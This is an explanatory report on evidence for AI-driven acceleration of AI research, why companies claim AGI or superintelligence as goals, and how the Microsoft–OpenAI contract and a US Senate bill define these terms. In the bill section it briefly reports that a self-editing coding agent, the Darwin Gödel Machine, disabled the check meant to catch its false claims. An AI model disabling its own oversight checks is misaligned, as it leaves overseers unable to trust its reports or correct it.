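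Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviews research on self-improving AI and finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further improvements. Existing studies do not show improvement that reliably accelerates.

### What the AI companies report

The most capable AI researchers, human or machine, work inside companies that publish little of their work, and most of the available figures come from the companies themselves.

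| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often its model beat human researchers at choosing what to do next | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, against 50% for its 2025 models |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
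| OpenAI | "RSI Index" of ability to help with AI research | 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding models internally | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

The share of code is a poor measure of research, because one line that changes how a model learns may matter more than ten thousand lines of routine software. The share of work that Claude leads is more relevant, but "leads" still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI has not published all the tasks in its index or how it combines them, so outsiders cannot tell what a score of 57.9 per cent means.

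Although Anthropic's index showed Claude leading a quarter of its research, the company did not find a sustained doubling of its pace of progress in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without doubling the company's progress if that quarter was easier or less important than the rest.

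OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI chose the milestone and also judged whether it had met it.

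*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a less encouraging outside test. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, but they illustrate that agents can run experiments without producing research that experts accept.

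### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the feedback from the available figures. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). In the simple model, *r* would be about 0.56, and one doubling of algorithmic efficiency would lead to about 2.3 doublings in total.

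The staff's estimate is probably too high, which would make *r* lower still. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. They also had almost no direct evidence for it. A result below the threshold is therefore reassuring about the recent past but is weak evidence about next year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, including results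 for unreleased models. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

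These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that the scores understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which made later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Most of the tests also have clear answers, unlike much real research.

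Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose the removals, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning that led to those conclusions. METR's conclusions are still better evidence than the companies' own announcements, because people outside Anthropic reached them after seeing the data.

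Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Cunningham and colleagues' rule, this doubling would pass the threshold if the newer model was no more than five points better, since 1.15⁵ ≈ 2. But the figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, and they are hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that only doubled. People may finish their own tasks much faster and then wait for experiments, or use the saved time for less important work.

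METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also concluded AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. The acceleration so far has come mainly from people using AI as an assistant.

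Even if the estimate of 1.9 is correct, it does not show that *r* is greater than 1. A factory that buys better machines once may double its output and then stay at the new level. To establish self-sustaining acceleration, researchers would have to show that each improvement in AI leads to a larger one without additional people or chips. METR's result measures the speed of progress, not the strength of the feedback, though it makes self-sustaining acceleration more plausible than it was in September, when Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation.

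### Automated research as the milestone

Some researchers and companies now pay more attention to when AI will automate AI research than to when it will become AGI. Good's argument requires only a machine that is skilled at designing machines, and Chalmers's restatement only an ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. A system could be excellent at AI research but unable to manage a restaurant or comfort a patient. It would not meet most definitions of AGI, but it might soon produce a successor that did.

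Automated research is also easier for a company to observe than general intelligence, because the company can record which experiments its models choose, how often people have to correct them and how fast the next model improves. OpenAI's next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. A paper by 22 researchers, published on 28 September 2026, includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

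Companies also use the milestone in their safety rules. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in November 2026, the first model at that level that it had released to the public. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the system card, which puts the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the November assessment shows that the company has already crossed it.

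The milestone is less useful for predicting what AI will do to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration plausible, in which AI improves quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at work that needs judgement or experience of the world. Someone who wants to know when machines will be able to do most jobs would still need a work-based definition of AGI.

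Automated AI research can also refer to either the share of the research that machines do or the speed at which AI improves. If AI did all of a company's research as well and as cheaply as people had, but a chip shortage kept progress at its old pace, the company would have automated its research without speeding it up. Another company might keep all its human researchers and triple its pace with AI's help. Forecasters should therefore specify which of the two they are predicting.

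## Why do some companies claim AGI or superintelligence as their own goal?

When Demis Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010, almost no company said it was trying to build AGI. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and several start-ups had all claimed AGI or superintelligence as a goal. Some also used the goal to recruit researchers, raise money and defend unusual arrangements for controlling the company.

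### The founding statements

In August 2010 Hassabis told the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, that he wanted to build AGI. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that he also wanted to speak briefly with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Hassabis founded DeepMind that November with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. The company said on its 2014 website, reproduced in *Who We Are*, that it was building "general-purpose learning algorithms" from machine learning and neuroscience.

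OpenAI followed in December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described existing systems as "impressive but narrow" and expected researchers to keep removing their limits until AI matched people on virtually every intellectual task. The statement refers to "human-level AI" and never mentions AGI. Sam Altman had been more direct in a private email to Elon Musk that June, writing that the mission would be "to create the first general AI". The email appears in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of founders' emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

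OpenAI adopted the term AGI in its 2018 Charter, which defines it in terms of economically valuable work. The draft Altman sent to Musk a week before publication used the phrase "economically-valuable creative work". The final version dropped "creative", so its definition also covers routine work.

Later companies made similar claims. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund in 2023, says it wants to unravel the mystery of AGI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers in 2024, set out to reach superintelligence by automating programming.

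Larger companies joined them in 2025. In a memo published by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's AI teams would become Meta Superintelligence Labs and work towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". In November Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", which he described as advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits.

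| Company | Year of statement | Stated goal | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | "Solve intelligence" | Investors, then Google |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit | Donors, then investors and customers |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | AGI | A hedge fund |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | "A safe superintelligence" | Investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | "Personal superintelligence for everyone" | Advertising |
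| Microsoft | 2025 | "Humanist superintelligence" | Software and cloud computing |

### Do they work differently from narrow AI companies?

DeepMind's best early evidence that it was developing general methods was DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Google DeepMind says DQN learned 49 games from only the pixels and an instruction to maximise the score. The programmers used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network for each one, so a fairly general method produced very narrow systems. Hodson notes that the system for Breakout, a game about bouncing a ball off a paddle, would fail if the paddle were moved up even slightly.

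AlphaFold fits DeepMind's mission less easily. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein and does little else. Its designers tailored its architecture to proteins and gave it comparisons of related proteins from many species. DeepMind had promised to solve intelligence first and then apply it to science, but with AlphaFold it made a major scientific advance without general intelligence.

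DeepMind could reply that such projects test its learning techniques and help pay for the longer search for AGI. Hodson adds that impressive results gave DeepMind leverage within Google. This argument is reasonable, but it would let almost any successful narrow project count as progress towards AGI. AlphaFold is good evidence of what DeepMind can do with deep learning, but much weaker evidence that it knows how to build a general system.

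Companies have kept the promise to put research ahead of revenue only while somebody else pays their costs. In 2017 DeepMind billed other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, £54 million, but it spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. OpenAI said in 2015 that it was free from any need for financial return. In a March 2019 draft announcement, it still planned to focus on new technology, "not commercial products". It was open to licensing, but otherwise planned to work out how to make money only after creating safe AGI. It began selling access to its models in 2020. By 2026 Altman was writing that OpenAI needed to build products to give people the benefits of AI.

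Safe Superintelligence has no product to sell and has kept closest to the original idea. Meta is at the other extreme. Zuckerberg put its product teams inside the superintelligence unit, and analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors mainly wanted better products that would sell more advertising.

The claim to be building one integrated system has become more convincing since language models arrived, because one model can now do the work of several separate products. But a company can build such a model without pursuing AGI. The Canadian company Cohere, for example, sells general-purpose language models to businesses without making AGI its mission.

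### Is anyone else responsible for the whole problem?

Founders of AGI companies often argue that someone needs to take responsibility for general intelligence as a whole, including its effects on society. A company that makes speech recognisers has little reason to take on that responsibility.

This argument was strong in 2010. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel tells Musser that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. Legg remembered a similar attitude around 2007. AGI researchers had little money and no large laboratory.

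By 2015 DeepMind had both, so OpenAI's founders objected to who was working on the problem rather than to a lack of work on it. In May of that year, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI said publicly that the world would need a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

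Safe Superintelligence had even more predecessors when it launched in 2024, and it emphasised focus instead. It called itself the first "straight-shot" superintelligence laboratory, free of product cycles and short-term commercial pressure. This distinguished it from OpenAI, which had by then become a large consumer business. But each new company makes it harder to claim that the problem has been neglected. Taking responsibility for AGI also does not require building it, since a government agency or an independent research institute could study and regulate the work of others.

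### Does the goal attract staff and money?

The founders' emails show that recruitment influenced how OpenAI presented itself. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted wording that would appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. OpenAI's policy of publishing its work also served this purpose. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term.

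OpenAI's mission seems to have helped it recruit researchers. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. Zaremba joined OpenAI, where the founding team earned $275,000 plus a small stake in the start-up investor Y Combinator. But OpenAI also competed on pay. It had first offered each founding member $175,000 and added $100,000 the day after the launch, when it expected DeepMind to make large counter-offers. The non-profit structure, the freedom to publish or the chance to work with one another may also have attracted the researchers. We can't tell how many would have joined a non-profit laboratory with a narrower goal.

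The goal also attracted some investors. Thiel, who feared that superintelligence would take too long to arrive, supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. According to Komo, a company directory, Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $32 billion with no product or revenue. Its investors must have had little to judge it by except its goal and its team.

OpenAI could not raise enough money from donations. It announced $1 billion in commitments in 2015, after Musk warned that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. In December 2018, Musk told his former colleagues that they needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI conceded in its 2019 draft that it had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit, and it created a company in which investors could make a profit.

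The founders also took AGI seriously in their emails to each other, which is evidence against some critics' conclusion that AGI is a marketing slogan. Sutskever appears to have been sincere, though far too optimistic. In July 2017 he told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He also expected researchers to solve robotics completely within three years, which they did not.

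People inside OpenAI were less sure of one another's motives. That September, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. If his co-founders could not tell whether he was driven by ambition or by belief in the mission, outsiders have little hope of telling.

### Does it help to be first?

The safety argument for building AGI starts from the assumption that somebody will build it anyway. If so, a careful developer might do more good by taking part than by criticising from outside. In its Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that the company's best safety work had come from studying its most capable models.

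That is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to powerful models, but a much weaker one for building them first. It also leaves out what happens when a new competitor speeds everyone up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder thinks the only existing developer has a 50 per cent chance of making AGI safely, and that the founder's own company would have a 70 per cent chance. If the founder's company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a safe outcome seems to rise to 60 per cent. But if the race leads both companies to cut corners, and this lowers each one's chance of making AGI safely by 15 points, the overall chance falls to (55 + 35) / 2 = 45 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent chance if the founder had not entered.

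Each founder probably also considers their own company safer than the others. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, seven of OpenAI's leaders left to form Anthropic, and Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence. They may all have been sincere, but together they increased the number of companies in the race. A reader commenting below the email archive raises this objection, arguing that DeepMind had no real competition before OpenAI.

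OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared a race to build AGI without time for adequate precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

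This promise was a serious attempt to limit the harm from racing, and it would have been costly to keep. In its 2019 draft announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing. In his 2023 essay, Altman cited the promise as a reason to trust the company's structure.

However, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. It would also have to admit that it was behind. A company that thinks a competitor could build AGI within two years will often think it could do so too, especially if both use similar methods. OpenAI has never announced that any rival met these conditions.

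The principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not include the promise. He wrote only that OpenAI may at times need to "collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before proceeding. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, interprets the omission as a sign that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI has left the Charter on its website and has not formally withdrawn the promise. But the promise would be much harder to keep now that OpenAI has grown from a non-profit laboratory in 2018 into a company that investors valued at $852 billion by May 2026.

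OpenAI has also shortened its official mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the versions in its annual tax filings and found that in 2024 the company deleted nearly everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The deleted text included the word "safely", as Gioino (2026) also reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The deletion is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety work, which depends on what its staff do, but it makes the mission statement less useful for holding the company to its earlier promises.

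### Does the goal justify unusual control?

If AGI could give its owner enormous power, an ordinary board of directors, whose main concern is the company's value, may be a poor choice to control it. DeepMind acted on this idea before Google bought it in 2014. Hodson reports that DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any AGI DeepMind created under the control of an Ethics Board. All three of DeepMind's founders reportedly sat on the board, but the companies did not publish its membership.

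The board would not have been very independent of DeepMind, though it might have restrained Google. Nobody has tested its power over AGI. Google took over DeepMind's health division in 2018, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's attempt to gain more independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

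At OpenAI, the founders' fear of concentrated power led to a dispute about their own company. In September 2017 they were negotiating a for-profit structure, and Musk wanted "initial control". He proposed to appoint four directors, while the other three founders would hold three seats. The board might later grow to 16, which would reduce his appointees' share of the votes to a quarter.

Sutskever and Brockman doubted that Musk would let his power shrink as AGI approached. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they should not create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. Musk ended the talks the same day and left the board the following February.

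In 2019, OpenAI adopted an unusual structure in which the non-profit's board controlled a new company, and only a minority of directors could own shares in it. Investors in the first round could make up to 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. This limit would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, which was the situation the founders had in mind.

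The board removed Altman in November 2023. WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports that two former directors testified about concerns over his truthfulness. Altman was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave if he did not return and Microsoft offered to hire them. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but not enough power to make the decision last.

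In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose, and removed its cap on returns. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control and a stake then worth $130 billion. Elon Musk claimed in court that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, so the verdict does not settle whether his claim was right. Musk plans to appeal.

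The belief that AGI is dangerous led DeepMind and OpenAI to limit their owners' power, which few companies do voluntarily. But those limits weakened as the companies came to depend on large investors or a parent company. Claiming AGI or superintelligence as a goal also doesn't commit a company to such limits. Meta, for example, says it is pursuing superintelligence, but Zuckerberg still controls most of its shareholder votes.

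### Why did companies switch to "superintelligence" in 2025?

Altman helped start the shift from AGI to superintelligence as a stated goal. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim for superintelligence. That August, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Zuckerberg had renamed Meta's AI group by then, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team in November. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main goal in February and artificial superintelligence as its ultimate goal in September.

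No company has published a full explanation, but several reasons are likely. By 2025 language models already met some lenient definitions of AGI, so AGI no longer sounded like a distant ambition. "Superintelligence" sounded more impressive, which mattered for recruiting while Meta was offering some researchers very large pay packages to leave their employers. Its hires included Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. Microsoft also had a contractual reason to avoid the term "AGI", because its agreement with OpenAI had restricted its pursuit of AGI until October 2025.

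The two terms had also become closer in meaning. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. This usage blurs the distinction between how wide a range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them.

In April 2026 Altman gave another reason to talk less about AGI. He wrote in a blog post, quoted by Desmarais, that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely. The new principles mention AGI only twice, while the much shorter Charter mentions it 12 times. But Altman wrote the post more than a year after OpenAI began to emphasise superintelligence, a word that does not make the technology sound any less powerful.

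The change was far from complete. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) still stated its mission in terms of AGI, and Google DeepMind still names AGI as the technology it expects to transform the world.

Some companies also use "superintelligence" to mean something less ambitious than Bostrom's definition. Suleyman wrote that Microsoft's version would tend to focus on particular domains, such as medical diagnosis. A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis but could do little else would be superhuman narrow AI. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" mainly describes who would use the system, and could apply to any sufficiently good assistant.

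### Who rejects the term or the goal?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that "AGI" is imprecise and has too much science-fiction baggage and hype. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares the result to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

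Anthropic's description of what it is trying to build is more precise and more demanding than most companies' definitions of AGI. A machine that matched a typical adult would not qualify. Anthropic avoids the word AGI, but a system that met its description would therefore satisfy most definitions of the term.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found his own company, objects to the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. Before his 2026 paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence, he used the term "advanced machine intelligence", which gave his company, AMI Labs, its name. He also doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. But he has long wanted machines that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, so he shares much of OpenAI's ambition even though he disagrees with it about the name and the method.

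Many academic researchers doubt that AGI should be the field's direct goal. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. When asked to choose, 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent prioritised pursuing AGI directly. About three-quarters thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Yet about 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until researchers could fully control such systems.

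So most respondents did not want to ban the goal or put it first. The survey is better evidence of opinion in universities than in the companies building the largest models. Its forecast about scaling is also hard to test, because developers have since combined larger models with new training methods and tools, and people disagree about whether that counts as scaling.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace seven overlapping movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which sought to improve the human population by controlling who had children. The movements, which give the acronym TESCREAL its letters, include transhumanism (enhancing human beings through technology), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the same ideas inspired the pursuit of AGI, and that promises of a future utopia distract people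 from present harms to workers, artists and minorities.

The history supports part of this account. DeepMind found its first big investor at a conference on the singularity, and Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist, sat on OpenAI's board. Another commenter on the email archive says both Musk and Altman had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But people in these movements disagree about AGI, and some of its strongest opponents come from them. The emails also show that fear of Google strongly influenced OpenAI's founding. Even if eugenicists had influenced every founder, that would not show whether AGI is possible or whether building it would be good.

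Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. They point out that engineers normally specify what a system is for and then test whether it does that safely. For example, a bridge has a maximum load, and a medical device has approved uses. Nobody can fully test a machine meant for any task, because nobody can list everything it might do. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with a defined purpose.

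Developers can reply that ordinary computers also have no single purpose, and that people test the programs they run on them. A hospital could likewise test a language model on the medical tasks it has planned. The developer cannot test every planned use this way, because it releases one model to millions of people with different plans. It can test for known dangers, such as help with making weapons, but some users will find uses that nobody tested.

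## How do laws and contracts define AGI and superintelligence?

A company can pursue AGI for years without defining it, but a contract or criminal law needs a definition because someone may lose money or go to prison depending on whether a system qualifies. Microsoft and OpenAI made valuable rights depend on AGI from 2019, and American politicians have since written three definitions of superintelligence that cover very different systems.

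### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its computing costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' later statements about the arrangement, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

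The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "system" in the singular, so a collection of narrow programs could not satisfy it together.

In its announcement of the partnership, OpenAI described AGI more ambitiously, as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and more fields than any one person. A system that did most paid work slightly better than ordinary employees would have met the contract's definition but not the announcement's.

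Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025), and its board held that power, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build its own AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so.

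An agreement in 2023 reduced that risk. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, that under the agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI still capped investors' returns at the time, so the threshold meant roughly that Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full.

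Defining AGI by profit is a sensible way to protect an investor, but it is a strange definition because it depends on prices. If OpenAI halved its prices, the same models would generate less profit and be further from qualifying as AGI.

News outlets disagreed about how the profit threshold worked. The Decoder says systems had to meet it as well as outperform people at most commercially valuable work. TechRepublic says either a declaration or the threshold would have been enough. It also matters whether systems had to be able to generate $100 billion or had to have generated it already, because a convincing forecast might establish the ability but only accounts can show that the money was made. OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

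### The expert panel and the terms of 2026

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. This suited Microsoft, which had the most to lose if the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft also gained the right to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI, and to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply to the models it trained.

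The panel needed a definition of AGI, but The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies disclosed neither its members nor its criteria. In a joint podcast, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear that they had no shared definition or timeline. In a joint statement that Willison dates to 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged but did not publish the definition.

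Two months later they rewrote the agreement. The announcement by Microsoft (2026) on 27 April never mentions AGI.

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers through Microsoft's cloud | Exclusive until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
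| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | The announcement does not mention it |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. Both are right about the payments and exclusivity, the two terms involving the most money. The announcement leaves unclear what happened to access to the research methods, so AGI may still have a small role in the contract. Even under the old terms, that access would have ended after 2030.

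The companies thus used dates and a sum of money in place of an event they could not define. Either company can check whether a date has passed, and OpenAI cannot bring the 2030 date forward by its own declaration.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill S. 2938. Its text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all three characteristics listed in the bill.

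1. **Autonomy.** The AI can enable software or a device to work on its own "for long stretches of time", in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives. A chess engine fails this clause because chess has fixed rules and one objective. The bill does not give a length of time, so a regulator would have to decide whether working alone for a day is long enough, or whether it takes a month.

2. **Human-level performance.** The AI can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour. Matching people is enough, so this clause describes AGI, whereas Bostrom's definition requires a system to exceed people greatly. The bill does not specify whether "human" means a typical adult or the best expert in each field. The reference to learning could exclude a model that stores no new long-term memories, as GPT-5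 did not.

3. **Self-modification.** The AI may be able to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The self-modification clause is the most unusual. Much of it is easy to satisfy, because the system need only "potentially" be able to modify itself, and the changes need only "plausibly" defeat oversight. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits itself, disabled the check meant to detect its false claims. It arguably modified its own functions in a way that defeated oversight, although it posed little threat to humanity.

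A system that poses no danger may still meet the definition, depending on how a court reads the words about risk. They may be a separate condition, so officials would have to show that a particular system poses such risks. Or they may only express Congress's view of what this kind of self-modification does, in which case the ability alone is enough.

It is also unclear whether a model modifies "its own functions" when it helps train its successor, since the successor is a different network and the old model may not change. If a court read the phrase narrowly, the bill would not cover the main process that Good and Chalmers thought would lead to superintelligence.

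The definition requires all three characteristics, so it would exclude some systems that Bostrom's includes, such as one far better than the best scientists in every field but unable to alter itself. It might also include some that Bostrom's excludes, such as a system that only matched ordinary people at most tasks but could work alone and rewrite its own code.

The words "can easily be modified" prevent a developer from escaping the definition by leaving out a component. A language model without tools cannot work on its own for long, but a programmer may be able to add a harness in an afternoon. It is less clear whether retraining the model for a month would count as an easy modification. That would be routine for a large AI company but impossible for almost anyone else, and the bill does not specify who has to find the change easy.

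A dispute over these words would have little immediate effect, because the bill attaches its duties to a different category, the "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At full capacity, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days.

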